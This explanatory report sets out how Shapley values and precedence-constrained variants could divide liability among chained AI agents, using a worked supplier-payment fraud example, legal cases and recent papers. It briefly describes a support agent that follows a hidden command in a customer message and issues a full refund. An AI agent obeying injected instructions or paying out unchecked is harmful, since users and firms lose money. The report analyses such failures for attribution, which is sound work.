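# Precedence-constrained Shapley values for dividing credit and liability among chained AI agents

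## Agent pipelines, shared harm and the Shapley value

An agent pipeline is a set of AI agents that together produce one result, with some agents using the output of others as input. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching records or sending money. Several firms may have built the agents, and if the result does harm, somebody has to work out how much of the harm each agent and the firm behind it should answer for. Some possible answers come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group produces together. Its best-known rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Precedence-constrained Shapley values adapt this rule to groups whose members depend on one another's work, as the agents in a pipeline do.

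Suppose a company uses three AI agents, each built by a different firm, to pay its suppliers. A retriever (R) searches the company's mail and records for a supplier's bank details, a drafter (D) turns them into a payment instruction, and an executor (E) checks the instruction and sends the money. One day R picks up an account number from a forged email. D copies the number into the instruction without noting that it differs from last month's. E sends €100,000 without checking that the name on the account matches the supplier's, and a fraudster withdraws the money.

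R's maker can argue that any careful drafter would have flagged the change. D's maker can argue that the forgery came from R and that checking was E's job. E's maker can argue that the instruction looked legitimate.

Agents already handle money in this way. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes ChatGPT Wallet, launched by OpenAI in November 2026, which lets agents pay merchants once the user approves each purchase. When an agent stays within its budget but buys the wrong thing, the loss could fall on the user, whose request may have been unclear, or on the company behind the model that misunderstood it. It could also fall on the seller, if the seller's own agent bargained harder, on the platform that ranked the offers, or on the firm that processed the payment. According to Wagman, no rule now determines who bears it. The evidence is also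 scattered across companies. In the case that opens Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), one sentence from a user triggers actions in several companies' systems, and each company can verify only the part it sees. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, adds that one agent may pick the next at run time, so that no human ever chose the combination, and that the harm may come from the agents' interaction rather than from any single agent's output.

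### The harm function

The dependency graph of a pipeline has an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. For the supplier payment, the graph is R → D → E. R is upstream of D and E, and E is downstream of R and D.

Dividing the harm requires a way to estimate what would have happened if an agent had behaved differently. Game theorists call any subset of the players a coalition. In a pipeline, a coalition is the subset of agents that an investigator assumes acted as they really did. The investigator replaces the behaviour of every other agent with a reference behaviour, which, depending on the method, may be doing nothing, a neutral placeholder or a competent substitute. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a broad class of methods that remove, replace or mask a component and then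 rerun the system. They also warn that the same subset of agents can have different effects under different execution orders or routing rules, so an investigator has to fix the order and rules for the comparison to be meaningful.

For the supplier payment, the reference behaviour is that of a competent substitute. If it were "nothing", no payment could go out unless all three agents took part, so every smaller coalition would be harmless only because no payment was made.

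The harm function, $v(S)$, is the expected harm when only the agents in $S$ act as they did, minus the expected harm when none of the agents do. Losing the whole €100,000 counts as 1. In this made-up example, the money would go astray in 2 cases out of 100 with three competent substitutes. With R, D and E all acting as they did, it goes astray in 82, and a bank stops the transfer in the other 18. The harm function for all three is therefore 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80. The other values are as follows.

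| Agents acting as they really did | $v$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| R | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 |
| E | 0.05 |
| R and D | 0.30 |
| R and E | 0.40 |
| D and E | 0.25 |
| R, D and E | 0.80 |

If only R acts as it did, the forged number enters the pipeline, but a competent drafter flags the change and a competent executor checks the name, so the expected harm rises by only 0.10. If R and E both act as they did, the drafter still flags the change, but E often ignores the flag. If D and E act as they did, a competent retriever supplies the details, but it would also sometimes accept the forgery, and nothing downstream would then catch the mistake.

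Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, builds a harm function of this kind for the steps of a single agent's run. The motivating example is a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden command to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and sends the customer a polite note. Shah keeps the steps in $S$ as they happened, has the same model choose all the other steps again, and records how often the run ends badly. This compares the agent's behaviour with its own second try rather than with a competent substitute's behaviour. A step that the model would nearly always have taken anyway therefore makes little difference on this measure, however bad the step was.

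### Averaging over orders

The harm in the table still has to be divided among the agents, and two simple ways of doing so do not add up to the total of 0.80. Charging each agent for the harm it does alone gives 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20, a quarter of the total. Charging each agent for the harm that replacing only that agent would have avoided gives 0.55 for R (0.80 − 0.25), 0.40 for D and 0.50 for E, which add up to 1.45, nearly twice the total.

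The ordinary Shapley value averages between these extremes. It treats the agents as joining the coalition one at a time, in some order. An agent's marginal contribution is the change in the harm function when it joins. If the order is R, D, E, then R adds 0.10, D adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and E adds 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Three agents can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | R adds | D adds | E adds |
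|---|---|---|---|
| R, D, E | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| R, E, D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D, R, E | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| D, E, R | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| E, R, D | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| E, D, R | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.267 |

Every row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The shares of that total are about 40 percent for R, 27 percent for D and 33 percent for E. An arbiter who applied these percentages to the whole €100,000 would be making a further choice, because the agents' conduct accounts for an expected loss of only €80,000.

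Nobody need write out all the orders. For $n$ agents forming the set $N$, agent $i$ gets a weighted sum over the coalitions $S$ that leave it out:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is $i$'s marginal contribution to the coalition $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The symbol $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ stands for the number of coalitions of the same size as $S$ that the other $n-1$ agents can form. For R, the fraction is 1/3 when neither D nor E comes before it, 1/6 when only D does, 1/6 when only E does and 1/3 when both do. The weighted sum, 0.10/3 + 0.25/6 + 0.35/6 + 0.55/3, is again 0.317. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at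 random".

The order in which agents join is used only for calculation. E joins before R in three of the six orders, although in the real pipeline E never acts before R has finished. When E joins first, competent substitutes do the retrieving and drafting, and E then performs its own step on their work.

Why this average and not some other? The usual defence is that it is the only rule with four properties, which Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, list as efficiency, linearity, null player and symmetry. In terms of harm they come to this:

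- Efficiency: the amounts add up to the whole harm, $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)$. Nothing stays unassigned and nobody pays for harm that did not occur.
- Symmetry: if two agents make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same amount. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for all such $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- Linearity: if two harms $v$ and $w$ follow from the same incident, say the lost money and the cost of the late delivery, dividing them separately and adding gives the same result as dividing the sum. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, $\phi_i(av+bw)=a\,\phi_i(v)+b\,\phi_i(w)$.
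- Null player: an agent that never changes the harm gets nothing. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.

Shapley's own list had three axioms because his version of efficiency, as Sobolev presents it in *Shapley value*, already covers players who contribute nothing.

The second property depends heavily on what the table contains. Two agents with identical marginal contributions get identical amounts, even if one sits upstream of the other or if one firm tested its agent for a year and the other for an afternoon. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley adopted the assumption from earlier theory that the function $v$ adequately represents the game. Anyone who thinks another feature of a pipeline bears on responsibility must either include it in $v$ or change the rule.

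The list of players matters in the same way, since the formula divides the harm only among them. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, simulated a payment system in which losses sometimes came from a dropped or delayed message rather than the agent's choices. A method that could vary only the agent's actions attributed the loss to the agent in every one of those episodes, about $114,000 in total. The agents in that test were simple deterministic programs, not language models, but the error comes from leaving the messages off the list and would arise with any agent. Sharma also avoids calling the resulting amounts "shares" because some of them can be negative. If restoring a lost message would have increased the loss, the fault that removed it gets a negative amount. An agent that mostly catches other agents' mistakes could also get a negative amount.

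### Dividends

The averages hide where the harm comes from. In the table R alone adds 0.10 and D alone 0.05, yet together they add 0.30. The extra 0.15 belongs to neither of them separately. Economists call it a dividend, after John Harsanyi's work of 1963: the part of the harm function due to a group acting jointly and to no smaller group within it. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) defines it as the value of a coalition less the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it,

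$$\Delta_v(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}\Delta_v(T),$$

where the empty coalition has dividend zero. One works upwards from single agents. The dividend of R and E is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25. For all three agents it is 0.80 less the six smaller dividends, which add up to 0.75, and that leaves 0.05.

The ordinary Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of the group that produces it:

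$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_v(S)}{|S|}.$$

| Group | Dividend | To R | To D | To E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.10 | 0.100 | – | – |
| D | 0.05 | – | 0.050 | – |
| E | 0.05 | – | – | 0.050 |
| R and D | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | – |
| R and E | 0.25 | 0.125 | – | 0.125 |
| D and E | 0.15 | – | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| R, D and E | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.267 |

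The largest dividend is the 0.25 that R and E produce together, through a forged number at one end of the pipeline and a missing check at the other. R has the highest share partly because it produces 0.10 alone and partly because it belongs to this pair.

Dividends also help explain why only one rule satisfies all four properties. Any harm function is a sum of pieces, one for each group, in which a fixed amount of harm, the group's dividend, occurs if the whole group acts as it did and none occurs otherwise. Within a piece, agents outside the group never change the harm, so the null player property gives them zero. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to the dividend. By linearity, each agent's total share is the sum of its shares in the pieces. A rule that splits dividends unequally must therefore violate at least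 one of the four properties. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of rules, the Harsanyi set, that divide each dividend among the group's members by any chosen weights, with equal weights giving the Shapley value.

Two special cases often come up in arguments about shared harm. Harm is jointly necessary when it occurs only if every one of several agents fails. With two agents and a harm of 1, neither causes harm alone, so the pair has a dividend of 1 and each agent gets one half. Harm is overdetermined when any one of several failures would have been enough to cause it. Each of the two agents alone then has a dividend of 1, the pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and each agent gets 1 − ½ = ½. The ordinary Shapley value therefore gives the same split in both cases, even though replacing just one agent would prevent the harm only under joint necessity.

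Researchers have tested both cases with planted faults. Shah set up a run that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total effect was 0.91, and the estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for a third, harmless step. Sharma's simulations included 70 episodes in which either of two lost or late messages could cause the loss on its own. Repairing one message at a time identified the planted cause in none of these episodes, while a Shapley calculation identified it in all of them.

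### Contribution, blame and liability

The same formula divides credit if $v$ measures how well a team of agents performs. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a 2025 paper on training language-model agents that work in teams, uses it this way. It treats each agent as a player, measures how much better the system performs with that agent present, and aims to turn the result into a training signal. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ turns every credit into a charge of the same size. The mathematics doesn't determine whether people should want the same four properties when dividing credit as when dividing liability.

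Even if one looks only at harm, "R's share is 40 percent" can mean at least three things.

It may be a statement about causal contribution, meaning how much R's conduct changed the expected harm, compared with the reference behaviour and averaged over the orders. The figure of 0.317 measures only this. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes another measure of causal contribution, a "degree of responsibility" equal to 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, each voter has degree 1/6, because five others must switch before any one vote decides the result. If the margin is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1. Those degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a whole, whereas the Shapley value would give each of the six voters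 one sixth.

It may be a statement about blame, which depends on what somebody knew or ought to have known. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death and may bear the full degree of responsibility for it, but the doctor may not be to blame if he did not know that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Halpern notes that in legal arguments, what the doctor should have known may matter more than what he did know. Someone can also bear blame without responsibility. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. One marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, yet each has degree of blame 1/10. In the pipeline, suppose that no retriever on the market could have told the forged email from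 a real one. If the table stays the same, R still has the largest causal contribution, though its maker may have done nothing wrong.

Or it may be a statement about legal liability, meaning who has to pay. AI agents cannot bear liability under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so a person or a firm must pay any damages. The amount may also deliberately differ from causal contribution. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) models accidents with several wrongdoers as "liability games", in which $v(S)$ is the damage that the people in $S$ would have caused without the others. Ferey and Dehez interpret the ordinary Shapley value as each party's degree of causation and let a judge add weights for fault.

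One of their cases, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), shows how much the weights can matter. Mrs Webb, whose leg had been weakened by polio in infancy, fell on the forecourt of the bank that employed her, and a hospital then negligently advised an amputation she did not need. The English Court of Appeal put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. The amputation would not have happened without the fall, so the ordinary Shapley value charges the bank for all of the damage from the fall and half of the damage from the amputation, £109,949 in total, and the hospital trust for the other half, £56,004. The court held the trust 75 percent responsible for the amputation and the bank 25 percent. The trust therefore paid £84,006 and the bank £81,947, although the trust's causal contribution was smaller.

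### Four positions

Writers who agree that R, D and E each contributed to the loss still disagree about how to assign responsibility for it. Some would average marginal contributions only over orders in which every agent joins after the agents it depends on, which gives the precedence Shapley value of Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern. Others keep all the orders and build the pipeline into the harm function, as the Myerson value does by letting agents produce jointly only if the graph connects them. Still others would look for one decisive agent instead of dividing the loss. This is the agent that acts at the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, as defined in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Lawyers tend to start with the firms and apply liability rules such as joint and several liability, under which a victim may recover the whole loss from any one liable firm, which can then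 seek contribution from the others.

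## The case for counting only orders that follow the pipeline

In five of the six orders in which R, D and E can join a coalition, at least one agent joins before an agent whose output it uses. In 1992 the mathematicians Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed leaving such orders out. Their precedence Shapley value averages only over the remaining orders, which are called admissible. For the supplier payment, the only admissible order is R, D, E, so this value assigns 0.10 to R, 0.20 to D and 0.50 to E. R's share of the harm is then about 13 percent, down from 40 percent under the ordinary Shapley value, and E's is about 63 percent, up from 33 percent.

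### Feasible coalitions and admissible orders

*The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) sets out the model, which requires a dependency graph without cycles. A coalition is feasible if it contains everything upstream of each of its members. In the supplier payment, R alone is feasible, and so are R and D together. D alone is not feasible because it lacks R, and R and E together are not feasible because they lack D. The harm function has to be defined only for feasible coalitions.

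An order is admissible if the coalition is feasible after every step. Write $\Pi_G$ for the set of admissible orders and $P_\pi(i)$ for the agents that join before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The precedence Shapley value is then

$$H_i(v)=\frac{1}{|\Pi_G|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_G}\bigl[v(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-v(P_\pi(i))\bigr].$$

If the graph has no arrows, every order is admissible and the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value.

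In the original papers, Algaba and van den Brink draw arrows from the player that joins later to the player that joins earlier, while Lee and colleagues draw them the other way. In this report, arrows point from upstream agents to downstream agents, and upstream agents join first. Arrows in other writers' examples are reversed where necessary.

A pure chain has only one admissible order, so no averaging is needed. Each agent is held responsible for the harm it adds in sequence. In the supplier payment, the chance of losing the money is 2 in 100 with three competent substitutes. It rises to 12 in 100 after R's work, 32 after D's and 82 after E's.

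The same result follows from the dividends. The ordinary Shapley value splits R and E's joint dividend of 0.25 equally between them. On a chain, the precedence Shapley value gives each group's entire dividend to its most downstream member. E is therefore responsible for 0.50, the sum of its own 0.05, the 0.25 it produces with R, the 0.15 it produces with D and the 0.05 that all three produce.

When agents work in parallel, more than one order can follow the pipeline, so averaging is needed again. Suppose the company adds a fraud checker (F) that reads R's result at the same time as D does, and E waits for both D and F. The graph is now a diamond, and only two of the 24 possible orders are admissible: R, D, F, E and R, F, D, E. Suppose the harm function is 0.05 for R alone, 0.15 for R and D, 0.20 for R and F, 0.45 for R, D and F, and 0.80 for all four.

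| Order of joining | R adds | D adds | F adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, D, F, E | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| R, F, D, E | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.35 |

D and F share the harm they produce together, as they would under the ordinary Shapley value. R and E have fixed places, so their amounts are the same in both rows.

### Hierarchical strength

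Faigle and Kern keep efficiency, linearity and the null player property, but replace symmetry with a property called hierarchical strength. An agent now counts as null if it adds nothing in any admissible order, even if it would have added something in an excluded order.

A small example of theirs, retold by Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz (2017) in *Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints*, has four tasks. Task 1 must come before task 3, and task 2 must come before tasks 3 and 4. The group earns a payoff of 1 once tasks 1, 2 and 4 are complete, and nothing before then. Five orders are admissible. In four of them, tasks 1 and 2 come first, in either order, and tasks 3 and 4 follow, also in either order. The fifth is 2-4-1-3.

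Among tasks 1, 2 and 4, task 4 comes last in the first four orders and task 1 comes last in the fifth. Task 2 never comes last, because task 4 depends on it. The hierarchical strengths of tasks 1, 2 and 4 are therefore 1/5, 0 and 4/5, and these are also their shares of the payoff. The ordinary Shapley value would give each a third.

In general, the hierarchical strength $h_i(S)$ of an agent $i$ in a feasible coalition $S$ is the fraction of admissible orders in which $i$ joins after all the other members of $S$. The axiom requires that, when a payoff or harm occurs only if the whole of $S$ takes part, the members share it in proportion to their hierarchical strengths. Without arrows, each member is equally likely to come last, so the axiom leads back to equal shares. Faigle and Kern proved that the precedence Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. It can also be written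 as

$$H_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i} h_i(S)\,\Delta_v^G(S),$$

where $S$ runs over the feasible coalitions and $\Delta_v^G(S)$ is the dividend of $S$, worked out from feasible coalitions only.

Algaba and colleagues object that deleting a task that earns nothing can change the other tasks' shares, even when no other task depends on it. Task 3 in the example is such a task. Deleting it leaves only three admissible orders and changes the shares of tasks 1 and 4 from 1/5 and 4/5 to 1/3 and 2/3. The effect can be large. If two unconnected players must both take part for a payoff of 1, each gets a half. Attaching a chain of useless players downstream of the first, for a total of $m$ players, reduces the first player's share to $1/m$. In a pipeline, a firm might reduce its share of a loss by attaching harmless agents after its own.

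Their remedy, the hierarchical solution, calculates each coalition's hierarchical strengths from the part of the graph that contains only that coalition, so useless players outside it have no influence. The remedy makes no difference on a pure chain, where the most downstream member of a group always joins last. Algaba and colleagues suggest using rules of this kind to divide the cost of cleaning a polluted river among the countries along it, according to their responsibility for the pollution.

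### Why the order of work might matter

One reason to drop the other orders is that they can pass through coalitions that could never run. If the reference behaviour is "nothing", a coalition of E alone has an executor but no instruction to execute. The result would show how E copes with missing input, which isn't what caused the loss. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the written instructions an agent follows. If the researcher deletes a script that a surviving rule refers to, the agent's score measures its tolerance for a broken document rather than the value of the script.

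This argument is much weaker when competent substitutes replace the missing agents, because the coalition of E alone can then run. Supporters of precedence can still argue that feasible coalitions are easier to evaluate from the evidence, since on a chain each one is the beginning of what really happened. To estimate the harm when R and D act as they did, an investigator takes the instruction D actually wrote and asks what a competent executor would have done with it. To estimate the harm when only E acts as it did, the investigator has to invent a search result and an instruction, then guess how E would have treated them. Four of the seven values in the supplier-payment table depend on invented input, and the precedence Shapley value uses none of them. For a chain of ten agents, it requires 10 values, while the ordinary Shapley value requires 1,023.

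Another argument is that an agent's maker should not have to answer for the conduct of later agents. Suppose E had checked the name carefully. The harm from R and D would have been 0.30, of which the ordinary Shapley value assigns R 0.175. Because E was careless, R's amount rises to 0.317, although R did the same thing in both cases. The precedence Shapley value assigns R 0.10 either way. On a chain, it makes an agent's amount depend on what the agent did and what it received, not on how the agents after it behaved. R's maker could in principle estimate its exposure without knowing who would build the executor.

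Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *FedMark-FM*, reject symmetry more directly. They design a market in which organisations sell parts of an AI system, such as document collections, prompts, safety data and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model). The players are the sellers, so the pipeline consists of components rather than agents. Because a retrieved passage changes what the prompt and adapter work with, Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that the sellers are not interchangeable. They count only orders in which retrieval comes first, followed by prompts and examples, then adapters, then preference and safety data. Sellers within a layer may join in any order.

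They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies four standard axioms and a fifth about the order of work. Under the fifth, each group's dividend goes to its members in the most downstream layer the group reaches. Most of the disagreement is about this axiom. Someone who thinks a retriever deserves part of what it produces jointly with an adapter will reject it, and the theorem gives them no independent reason to accept it.

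Experiments by Tran-Truong and colleagues show that the choice of orders matters for payment. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the ordered and unordered rankings of sellers correlated at 0.76, and the sets of sellers that the market selected overlapped by about two thirds. Accuracy on new tasks hardly changed, with a difference of 0.004 and a margin of 0.014. The researchers therefore call the ordered rule a "payment-fairness choice", and testing how well the system performs cannot settle which payments are fairer.

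### Root causes and immediate causes

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) apply a similar idea to explaining a model's predictions. Their players are the features the model uses, such as a person's age or education. Symmetry forces two features that carry the same information to share the credit equally. Frye and colleagues argue that if one feature is known to determine the other, we might want to give all the credit to the cause and none to its effect.

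They drop symmetry and let the user choose a weight $w(\pi)$ for each order, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\bigl[v(P_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-v(P_\pi(i))\bigr].$$

Any such weights preserve efficiency, linearity and the null player property. Equal weights on all orders give the ordinary Shapley value, and equal weights on only the admissible orders give Faigle and Kern's value. The user doesn't need to know the whole causal graph. Someone who knows only that age precedes education can exclude just the orders that contradict this. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) investigates efficient ways to compute these values.

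Frye and colleagues describe two ways to use causal knowledge. The "distal" approach adds causes before their effects to favour root causes, while the "proximate" approach adds effects first to favour immediate causes. In one experiment, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Under the distal approach, they added age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest value under this ordering, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 percent accuracy. Sex helped to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so it could receive credit that would otherwise have been shared with those features.

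In a second experiment, Frye and colleagues simulated two datasets of university admissions in which men were admitted at a higher rate than women. In the first, this was only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. To detect the difference, they had to reverse the order and let the choice of department join before gender. Gender's value was then about zero in the first dataset and clearly positive in the second. Ordinary Shapley values were non-zero in both, so they could not distinguish the two.

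A third experiment used recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, to detect seizures. When earlier steps had to join first, the Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the later steps added little new information. Ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten across the whole recording.

If effects joined first, the only order left for the supplier payment would be E, D, R. E would answer for 0.05, D for 0.20 and R for 0.55, which nearly reverses the result of the precedence Shapley value. Knowing the graph isn't enough to choose between the two orderings, so supporters of the precedence Shapley value also need the premise that each agent should be judged on the work it actually received.

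The names "distal" and "proximate" can also mislead. In the census data, letting causes join first favours them because their effects mostly repeat the same information. In the supplier payment, the same ordering assigns most of the harm to E, the immediate cause, because each failure does more damage when others have already occurred. Algaba and van den Brink note that joining last is an advantage when players add more to larger coalitions. Joining last is therefore a disadvantage when what players add is harm.

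Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal order would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise having an expert check the order. This is easier for a software pipeline than for census data, because the pipeline's logs can record which agent received whose output.

### Weights for trust and risk

Faigle and Kern treat all admissible orders as equally likely. Lee and colleagues relax this in their Priority-Aware Shapley Value, which keeps the graph as a strict constraint and also gives each player a positive weight $\lambda_i$ for considerations such as trust or legal risk. Let $\pi_t$ be the player that joins at step $t$, and let $M_t$ be those of the first $t$ players that have nobody downstream of them among the first $t$. An admissible order then has probability

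$$p(\pi)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the last player to the first. The candidates for last place are the players with no one downstream of them, and a candidate with a larger weight is more likely to be chosen. We then remove the chosen player and fill the place before it in the same way. The factor $|M_t|$, the number of candidates, makes all admissible orders equally likely when the weights are equal, so the rule then gives the precedence Shapley value.

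A larger weight means joining later, not simply paying or earning less. Lee and colleagues would give large weights to suppliers of copied or risky data, so that this data is judged by what it adds when better data is already present.

In a simpler version of the payment pipeline, R passes an account number to a drafter D and a name checker C, which work in parallel. The loss is 1 if all three fail and 0 otherwise. The two admissible orders are R, D, C and R, C, D, and in each the whole loss appears when the last agent joins. If an arbiter trusts D less than C and sets $\lambda_D=3$ and $\lambda_C=1$, D joins last with probability 3/4, so D answers for 0.75, C for 0.25 and R for nothing. Changing the weights changes how D and C split the loss, but R's weight cancels out of the formula. No choice of weights gives R any share, although the loss would not have happened without its failure. The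 ordinary Shapley value would charge each agent a third.

Lee and colleagues make this result an axiom called maximal support. When a payoff requires every member of a feasible coalition to take part, only members with nobody downstream of them in that coalition may receive any of it. They prove that a rule with efficiency, linearity, the null player property and monotonicity satisfies this axiom if and only if it uses only admissible orders. Monotonicity here means that nobody gets a negative amount if adding players never lowers the total.

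The proof of one direction is short. Suppose a rule gives some probability to an order in which an agent $j$ joins before an agent upstream of it. Let $k$ be the last of $j$'s upstream agents to join, and let $T$ consist of $j$ and everything upstream of $j$. Then $k$ is the last member of $T$ to join in this order. If the harm occurs only when all of $T$ fails, $k$ is charged for it in this order, so its overall share is positive. But the axiom requires $k$'s share to be zero, because $j$ is downstream of $k$. Anyone who wants an upstream agent to bear part of a jointly necessary harm must therefore allow some orders that run against the pipeline, or give up one of the other properties.

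Large graphs can have too many admissible orders to list, so Lee and colleagues sample them. Their sampler starts from any admissible order and repeatedly picks two adjacent players at random, in places $t$ and $t+1$. If one is upstream of the other, it leaves them in place. Otherwise, it divides the average weight of the players in $M_t$ before a swap by the average after it. It makes the swap with a probability equal to that ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. In the example with D and C, it always makes a swap that puts D last and makes the reverse swap one time in three. Over many steps, D is last three quarters of the time, which matches the formula.

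In simulations, the number of steps needed to get a representative sample grew roughly with the square of the number of players. A few hundred sampled orders gave small errors, and the method remained practical with 8,192 players. Those tests used payoff functions that took little computation. For AI agents, most of the computation would come from rerunning the pipeline for each coalition.

The weights are a judgment, so Lee and colleagues propose a check called priority sweeping, which varies one player's weight from very small to very large, keeps everything else fixed and tracks how that player's value changes. If the value hardly changes, a dispute about the weight matters little in practice. On a pure chain the value never changes, since there is only one order. Extreme weights can sometimes have the same effect as adding an arrow to the graph, but no weight can delete or reverse an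 arrow.

A test of the method simulated a data market with eight providers, some of which had copied or altered data from others. The ordinary Shapley value gave a provider of copied images too much credit. The precedence Shapley value could give that provider a negative value, because the originals were already present when the copies joined. Larger weights on the copier and on a provider of mislabelled images lowered their values further.

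The values also depended on the graph. On the census data, a more detailed graph gave noticeably different values from Frye and colleagues' simple division into causes and effects. When Lee and colleagues added or removed one arrow at a time, most changes shifted the values by less than 5 percent, but a few had much larger effects. They consider this sensitivity appropriate, because two people who claim the same discovery deserve different credit depending on whether one of them built on the other's work. For a pipeline, the same check would show which arrows an arbiter needs to verify carefully. If agents send work back and forth, the graph has cycles and no order is admissible. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) allows cycles by penalising orders that violate an arrow instead of forbidding them.

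### A test on an agent's instructions

Li and colleagues come closest to testing these ideas on language-model agents with their method SkillSV, published in August 2026. Its players are the parts of a "skill", a document of rules, examples and scripts that tells one agent how to do a kind of task, rather than separate agents. The payoff for a group of parts is the agent's score on a set of tasks when it has only those parts. The experiments therefore divide credit among the parts of one agent's instructions, and no agent in them passes faulty work to another.

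A program reads the skill and records which parts depend on which others. For instance, a rule that runs a script can be added only after the script. Parts of the same section must also be added together where possible, so that the agent doesn't have to work from fragments of several sections. The method samples orders that meet both conditions, but not with equal probability. Suppose a skill has three parts, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and $y$ depends on $x$. The sampler produces $z,x,y$ half of the time and each of the other two feasible orders a quarter of the time, whereas Faigle and Kern would give each order a probability of one third. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a different sampler would produce different values.

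Deleting a part removes its content and shortens the text the agent reads. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues compare deletion with padding, which replaces the part with neutral filler of the same length. They treat the value under padding as the value of the content, and the difference between the padding and deletion values as the penalty for its length. A useful but long-winded part is then a candidate for shortening. They ran both versions on only one of their four benchmarks, OfficeQA, which tests question answering from documents.

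Running an agent for every coalition takes a lot of compute. With 50 parts, 40 tasks and 10 orders, a full comparison of both versions would take 40,800 runs. Li and colleagues instead used 12 orders with eight tasks each. They kept the same tasks throughout an order so that differences in difficulty would largely cancel out, and stopped early once the score was within 0.05 of the full skill's score.

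Li and colleagues first tested SkillSV on artificial skills whose parts had known relationships. In a redundant pair, either part was enough, while the parts of a complementary pair worked only together. The skills also included a harmful part and a useless one. SkillSV identified all of these roles correctly. They mainly compared it with leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time, along with anything that depends on it, and records the drop in score. Leave-one-out gave the redundant pair no credit and counted the value of the complementary pair twice. They found a similar redundant pair in a real skill for editing spreadsheets, where removing either part barely changed the score but removing both clearly lowered it.

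They then checked whether the parts' values added up to the gain the skill's content produced. In the table, 1.00 means a perfect match.

| Benchmark | Measured gain | SkillSV total ÷ gain | Leave-one-out total ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 0.150 | 0.97 | −0.83 |
| OfficeQA (documents) | 0.198 | 0.95 | 4.43 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 0.500 | 0.96 | −1.00 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 0.050 | 1.04 | −10.00 |

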